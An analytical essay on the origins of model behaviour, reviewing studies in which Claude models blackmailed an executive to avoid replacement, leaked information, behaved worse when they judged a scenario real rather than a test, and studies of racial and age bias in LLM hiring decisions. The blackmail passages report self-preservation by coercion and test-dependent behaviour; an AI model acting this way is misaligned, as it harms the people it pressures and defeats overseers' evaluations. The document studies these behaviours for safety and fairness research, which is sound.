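Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without being likely to hurt anyone offstage. The comparison depends on whether the model distinguishes role-play from real situations. To look into this, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test. In 500 runs, the model classified the situation as a test 64.8% of the time and as real 21.4% of the time. It blackmailed Johnson in 6.5% of the runs it classified as a test and 55.1% of those it classified as real.

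If the model had been playing a part for its examiners, the difference should have gone the other way. However, the researchers could not randomly assign whether the model believed it was being tested, and the runs in which it missed the signs of a test may also have been those in which it reasoned less carefully in general. Anthropic also acknowledges that what a model writes about its situation may not match what drives its behavior. And a model can follow the conventions of a thriller without considering whether it is in a test.

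### Stories about AI

Kutasov and colleagues found that, in a related scenario where an AI can sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much less when the AI was called Claude than when it had another name. They suggest that the model treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and draws on what its pretraining text implies about AI characters, probably through science fiction. The name effect is good evidence that safety training had become attached to the Claude character, but weaker evidence that the misbehavior comes from stories about AI, since the model could have learned how a threatened character behaves from stories about people.

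Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on four versions of the same data. The first was ordinary web text. The second left out documents that discussed AI or portrayed intelligent machines as evil, about 9% of the pretraining data. The third added invented documents about AIs that behaved badly, and the fourth added invented documents about AIs that behaved well. They then gave each base model questions in which an AI had to choose between an acceptable action and a harmful but useful one. Some questions came from articles and had matching invented documents, while others came from textbooks and had none.

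| Pretraining text | Harmful choices, article questions | Harmful choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

What a model reads about AI therefore affects how it answers as an AI. Removing the text is more informative than adding documents, because it tests whether ordinary writing about AI makes a difference, while adding documents tests only whether invented writing can. Each question had two options, so guessing would produce 50% harmful choices, and the models that scored 45% and 51% may have had no strong inclination either way. The documents about bad behavior also made no difference on the textbook questions.

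Post-training changed the models' ranking. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text made harmful choices 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one trained on extra documents about good behavior. The model trained on extra documents about bad behavior also made fewer harmful choices than the one trained on ordinary text, so adding text about misbehaving AI does not reliably produce a worse-behaved assistant. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may correct a bad habit more easily when the training text has included clear examples of it.

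The experiment also cannot separate the influence of fiction from that of nonfiction, because the filter removed novels, news reports and safety research together. Safety researchers, too, have written at length about machines that resist shutdown. The models were small, and they answered multiple-choice questions instead of acting as agents.

### What retraining Claude revealed

Kutasov and colleagues considered three possible origins for the misconduct in Claude 4 models. Safety training could have accidentally rewarded it, training for other skills could have produced it as a side effect, or it could have come from pretraining and persisted because safety training did not cover the situations where it occurs. They now favor the third explanation. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats without tools, which gave the model little training in behaving well as an agent.

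A smaller version of the post-training process lowered the misconduct rate slightly, which is some evidence that safety training was not teaching the model to misbehave. But this version concentrated on safety data, so it provides little evidence about possible side effects of training for coding and other skills.

They then tried several kinds of additional training:

- About 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted a temptation much like those in the tests lowered Sonnet 4's average misconduct rate from 22% to 15%.
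- Examples of the same kind in which the assistant also discussed its values and ethics lowered it to about 3%.
- Conversations in which a user had an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice worked equally well, with about one twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set of temptation examples.
- In a separate experiment, documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), together with stories about admirable AIs, lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

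The stories were not about blackmail, and many described events as ordinary as a difficult conversation. The improvement also persisted through a later stage of reinforcement learning. Explaining the reasons for good conduct evidently changed behavior more than giving examples alone, at least in these Claude models.

None of this identifies the original source. Aspirin relieves headaches, but a lack of aspirin does not cause them. Stories about good AIs could reduce blackmail even if the model had learned it from crime reports about people. The advice conversations lowered the rate about as far as anything else did, and in those the person with the dilemma was always human. **When several quite different kinds of training stop a behavior, the success of any one of them is weak evidence of where the behavior came from.**

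Anthropic has publicly claimed more than this evidence supports. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) reports that the company now attributes the blackmail mainly to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Kutasov and colleagues write more cautiously that the model "most likely" learned its expectations from science fiction. Their experiments support a source somewhere in pretraining. Summerfield and colleagues point out that pretraining text is also full of people who deceive others and grab power, whom a model could copy just as well.

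### Is it a disposition of the model's own?

Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Johnson in 86% of runs when it was threatened with replacement, even without any instruction to pursue a goal. GPT-4.1 did so only when there was also a conflict of goals, which suggests that models don't share a general drive to protect themselves. Goals also mattered when there was no threat. Anthropic gave Opus 4 eight different goals in the leaking scenario, and the rate of leaking ranged from 2%, when the goal was to put ethical principles first, to 84%, when it was to protect individual autonomy. A plain instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37%. Opus 4 was ready to misbehave under pressure, but its instructions strongly affected how often it did.

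The Decoder reports that Anthropic's researchers, looking for a cause inside the model, identified patterns of activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotions such as despair and calm. In a test like the 2025 scenario, the model chose blackmail in 22% of cases. Strengthening the despair pattern raised the rate, and strengthening the calm pattern lowered it. (Kutasov and colleagues give a rate near zero for Sonnet 4.5, so the test or the version of the model presumably differed.) Desperate people also do things they would otherwise avoid, and the model may have learned this connection from human writing. Desperate characters in fiction, human or artificial, behave that way too, so the finding fits several of the explanations.

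An auditor could narrow down the explanations with a test that needs no retraining. A base model would continue the same scenario, but with Alex as a human employee who faces dismissal. If the human Alex blackmailed as often as the AI Alex, fiction about AI would not be needed to explain the blackmail. If only the AI Alex did, writing about AI would become the most likely explanation. The base model should predate the 2025 study, since later models may have been trained on text about Alex and Johnson.

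## Does a human origin excuse a pattern?

Blackmail by an AI agent would harm its victims just as much if the agent had learned it from stories about desperate humans. An auditor might still want to know where a pattern came from in order to judge whether it is a fault, choose a remedy, and predict where else it will appear. Knowing the origin helps least with the first of these. Hiring is a good test case because researchers have measured how real employers treat applicants and have given similar applications to language models.

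### How employers treat applicants

Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent 83,643 fictitious applications for entry-level jobs at 108 large companies. Most jobs received four pairs of applications, each pair with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively white name. The researchers also randomly varied the applicants' sex and age, then recorded whether the employer tried to contact each applicant within 30 days.

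Employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. Applicants over 40 were 0.6 percentage points less likely to hear back than younger ones. Men and women did equally well on average, but some companies favored men and others favored women. The racial gap also varied by company, and the most discriminatory fifth accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost.

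### What audits of language models find

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) adapted this design for 14 language models. Each model read a job posting and one candidate's profile, then answered "yes" or "no" to offering the candidate a phone interview. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, favored white names by 2.12 points, almost exactly the employers' average gap of 2.1 points in the original study (the paper gives this gap as 1.6). The 13 newer models either had no significant racial gap or favored Black names, by up to 3 points. Most of them also favored women.

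GPT-3.5 may have inherited the employers' bias, and later post-training may have overcorrected it. Gao and colleagues suggest something similar, but they tested only one model from 2023 and no base models. GPT-3.5 also favored men by 1.9 points, while employers on average did not.

*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of ten open models. Each model chose between two job candidates, and the researchers varied the name and graduation year of one of them. Before post-training, Gemma 3 and Granite 4 penalized Black applicants by about 7 points. Afterwards the penalty almost disappeared, which fits the explanation that post-training removed a bias from pretraining. Across the other models, though, the average change in the racial gap was close to zero.

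Age bias moved the other way. Post-training made eight of the ten models less favorable to older applicants, and the average change across all ten was 3.6 points. Results from the intermediate versions of Olmo 3 suggest that supervised fine-tuning caused the change.

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. When models ranked several candidates, the advantage of being listed first was about twice as large as the largest demographic effect, though that difference could be due to chance.

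The models also recognized the usual kind of audit, in which the candidates have identical qualifications. They ranked these candidates equally and, when asked to explain the request's purpose in their own words, usually called it a test of fairness or bias. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore took their ranking results from groups of candidates with differing qualifications, where the models rarely mentioned unprompted that they were being tested.

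### Are the gaps comparable?

The table shows each gap in percentage points. A negative number means that the group did worse than white, male or younger applicants.

| Who decided | Share accepted | Black names | Women | Older applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 108 employers (Kline and colleagues) | 24% | −2.1 | 0 | −0.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (Gao and colleagues) | 91% | −2.1 | −1.9 | not tested |
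| Newer models (Gao and colleagues) | 13% to 81% | +0.1 to +3.0 | −0.1 to +5.8 | not tested |
| Ten post-trained models (Bone and colleagues) | about half, by design | mostly positive | mostly positive | −1.2 to −12.7 |
| Five current models (Vohra and Ravikiran) | 56% | −0.2, not significant | not significant | not tested |

GPT-3.5 matches the employers less closely than it appears to, because it accepted nearly everyone. Employers contacted white applicants about 9% more often than Black applicants, while GPT-3.5 accepted white applicants only about 2% more often. But employers passed over Black applicants about 3% more often than white applicants, while GPT-3.5 rejected Black applicants about 27% more often. The odds of acceptance, which are the chance of acceptance divided by the chance of rejection, reflect both differences. A Black name lowered these odds by about 11% with employers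 and 23% with GPT-3.5.

The tasks differed as well. An employer can interview only a limited number of people, but GPT-3.5 could output "yes" for everyone. Its prompts also included only the company, job title, location and date from each posting.

The age gaps are even harder to compare. An employer can contact two similar candidates, but the models in the study by Bone and colleagues had to choose one, so a slight preference could decide the result. The researchers also compared applicants under 35 with applicants over 45, while Kline and colleagues divided theirs at 40. The models may well penalize age more than employers do, but we can't tell from these studies how much more. The finding about post-training is firmer because both versions of each model did the same task.

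### Why discrimination law looks at effects

In the United States, an employer who treats applicants differently because their names suggest their race engages in disparate treatment. Kline and colleagues explain that this holds whether the motive is dislike or a belief about productivity. A second legal test, based on effects, applies to practices that look neutral but put one group at a disadvantage. US lawyers call this disparate impact, and British lawyers call it indirect discrimination.

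The British case of *Essop v Home Office* shows why origin matters so little to this second test. The Home Office required staff to pass an assessment before promotion to certain grades. According to the UK Supreme Court's press summary, ethnic minority and older candidates passed less often, and nobody knew why. The court ruled in 2017 that the claimants did not have to explain the difference. Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Essop v Home Office* notes that no earlier definition of indirect discrimination had required claimants to explain their group's disadvantage. Claimants must still show that the practice caused the disadvantage, and the employer can then defend the practice as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

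By the same reasoning, an older applicant whom a model rejected would not need to know whether the penalty came from web text or fine-tuning. The employer could not answer the applicant's claim by showing that human recruiters have the same bias, and would have to justify using the model.

An effects test still needs a sensible unit of comparison. US regulators commonly look for a selection rate below four-fifths of the most successful group's rate and a statistically significant difference. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) applied this rule to about 4 million real applications screened by one company's software, which was not a language model and judged applicants by how they played online games. Overall, Black applicants' selection rate was 90% of white applicants', which passes. When the researchers examined each job separately, about one in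 ten jobs failed for Black applicants, even after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

The rule can also miss unequal treatment. Employers in the experiment by Kline and colleagues contacted Black applicants at 92% of the rate for white applicants, so on average they would pass even though they responded to names. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old guidelines on effects for review. Withdrawing them would not by itself change the law.

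### The case for human practice as a standard

Human practice is sometimes worth copying. A translator who expands "A&E" for Italian readers is doing the job well, and an audit that penalized a model for the same choice would encourage worse translations.

*LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* (Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi, 2026) makes a similar argument about cognitive biases. People tend to prefer a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate, although the two are equivalent. This preference is a logical error, but a doctor may reasonably cite the survival rate to give a patient hope. Dentella and colleagues argue that such habits often lead people to satisfactory decisions, so developers should not assume that removing them all would be an improvement.

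They also deny that a model without biases would be neutral. Suppose a self-driving car is heading for three pedestrians and could swerve to hit one instead. A car with omission bias stays on course, but removing the bias means deciding that the car should swerve, which is a moral choice too.

This is a good argument against automatically removing every human bias, but it does not show which ones to keep. Dentella and colleagues suggest judging a bias by how well it works in practice, and acknowledge that this depends on the context and whose interests count. They treat social stereotypes separately because there is broad agreement that developers should reduce them.

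**A human habit is a good standard for a model only when people have a good reason for it.** Explicitation, in which a translator states what the source text only implies, helps readers. Models also learned some of their stiff, literal translation from people, but it doesn't help readers. Employers commonly prefer applicants with white-sounding names, but the law forbids them to act on that preference.

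### The case against

Even a tolerable human habit can become harmful when one model repeats it across millions of decisions. An applicant who meets a biased recruiter can apply elsewhere and may be treated differently. When Bommasani and colleagues reanalyzed the data from the experiment with 108 employers, the number of applicants whom every employer rejected was about what independent decisions would produce. With the screening software, repeated rejection was more common than chance would predict. Of the people who applied for ten jobs, the software recommended rejecting 4% every time.

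Bone and colleagues found a similar danger with language models. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that applicant less than half the time. Base models excluded 5.6% of applicants and post-trained models 17.3%. Most of the increase came from the post-trained models agreeing more closely about qualifications, which is partly an improvement. But the post-trained models also excluded older applicants more often than younger ones (20.1% versus 14.5%).

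*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions how much weight to give such figures, arguing that getting a job matters more than passing the first screen. An applicant who fails one screen may still find work, and one who passes may fail the interview. This is a fair objection to using exclusion rates to measure unemployment, but applicants who fail every screen cannot reach an interview.

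Users' expectations are another reason not to judge models by a human standard. Dentella and colleagues note that people tend to trust automated tools too much and to think of language models as impartial. A manager who would question a colleague's hunch about an older applicant may accept the same judgment from a model. Being as fair as the average recruiter is therefore not enough if the employer bought the model as a fairer alternative.

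### Choosing a remedy

Knowing a pattern's origin is more useful once an auditor has decided that the pattern is a fault. If the cause is bad examples in the training data, a developer can correct or remove them, as Li and colleagues did when they polished unnatural translations. Dentella and colleagues think balanced data can also reduce social stereotypes. They expect cognitive biases to be harder to correct this way, because these biases appear throughout language and someone has to decide what the unbiased answer would be.

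The evidence suggests that the age penalty comes from fine-tuning, so starting by filtering the pretraining text would probably waste a developer's effort. Bone and colleagues recommend that companies build their own tuning data instead of all using the same public collections, which should at least make their models' mistakes less alike. Skipping fine-tuning would have a drawback, because in Olmo 3 the supervised stage increased the age penalty but also improved the model's choice of qualified applicants more than any other stage did.

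Sometimes the person using the model can fix the problem. If a model softens insults only when it has no instructions about them, a client can ask it to keep them as strong as the original. An employer can shuffle the order of candidates to cancel the advantage of being first. But instructions don't always help. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their hiring prompts, the racial comparison did not change measurably.

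Telling users about a pattern is the best remedy when it suits some of them and not others. A translation service could disclose that it tones down swearing and offer a version that doesn't. Disclosure would be a poor remedy for the age penalty, because the rejected applicant isn't the user and can't switch the penalty off.

Other remedies work whatever a pattern's origin. An employer can remove names and graduation years from applications so that a model cannot respond to them. Other details may still reveal an applicant's group, so the employer also has to check the results. The screening software that Bommasani and colleagues studied used no explicit information about race, and its developer tried to remove bias from every model, yet its results for some jobs still failed the four-fifths test.

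A remedy that targets the wrong origin can leave the pattern intact. *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026) describes a hiring game in which candidates from four invented ethnic groups were equally likely to succeed. People who hired a doctor from one group, the Tufa, and received bad feedback were unlikely to hire another, and language models were even more likely than people to form such biases. Deleting stereotypes from the training data could not prevent this, because nobody had written any about the Tufa, but limiting how much the model concludes from a few results might.

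### Predicting where else it will appear

An auditor can also use a pattern's origin to decide what to test next. If the age penalty comes from fine-tuning examples, it may appear in other models trained on the same examples, and in other decisions where age is visible, such as lending. Kline and colleagues found larger racial gaps among employers in industries where more jobs involve dealing with people. If the model's racial gap comes from imitating employers, it should therefore be wider for shop assistants than for warehouse staff. An equal gap for both jobs would count against imitation, but not decisively, because the model learned from writing about work and not from employers' callback records.

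### Reporting a flagged pattern

An auditor should report the measurements separately from the judgment of whether the pattern is a fault, so that readers who disagree with the judgment can still use the evidence. The template below uses the age penalty as an example.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Human rate | Employers contacted applicants over 40 less often than younger ones, by 0.6 points |
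| Model rate | Ten post-trained models chose older applicants less often, by 1.2 to 12.7 points |
| Comparison group | 108 large US employers filling entry-level jobs; the models chose between two candidates for graduate jobs, so the rates are not directly comparable |
| Evidence on origin | The penalty grew after post-training in eight of ten models; intermediate versions of Olmo 3 point to supervised fine-tuning |
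| Confidence | High that post-training increased the penalty in most of these models; low on how far they exceed human recruiters |
| What was not tested | Recruiters choosing between the same candidates, full résumés, closed commercial models, and which fine-tuning examples are responsible |
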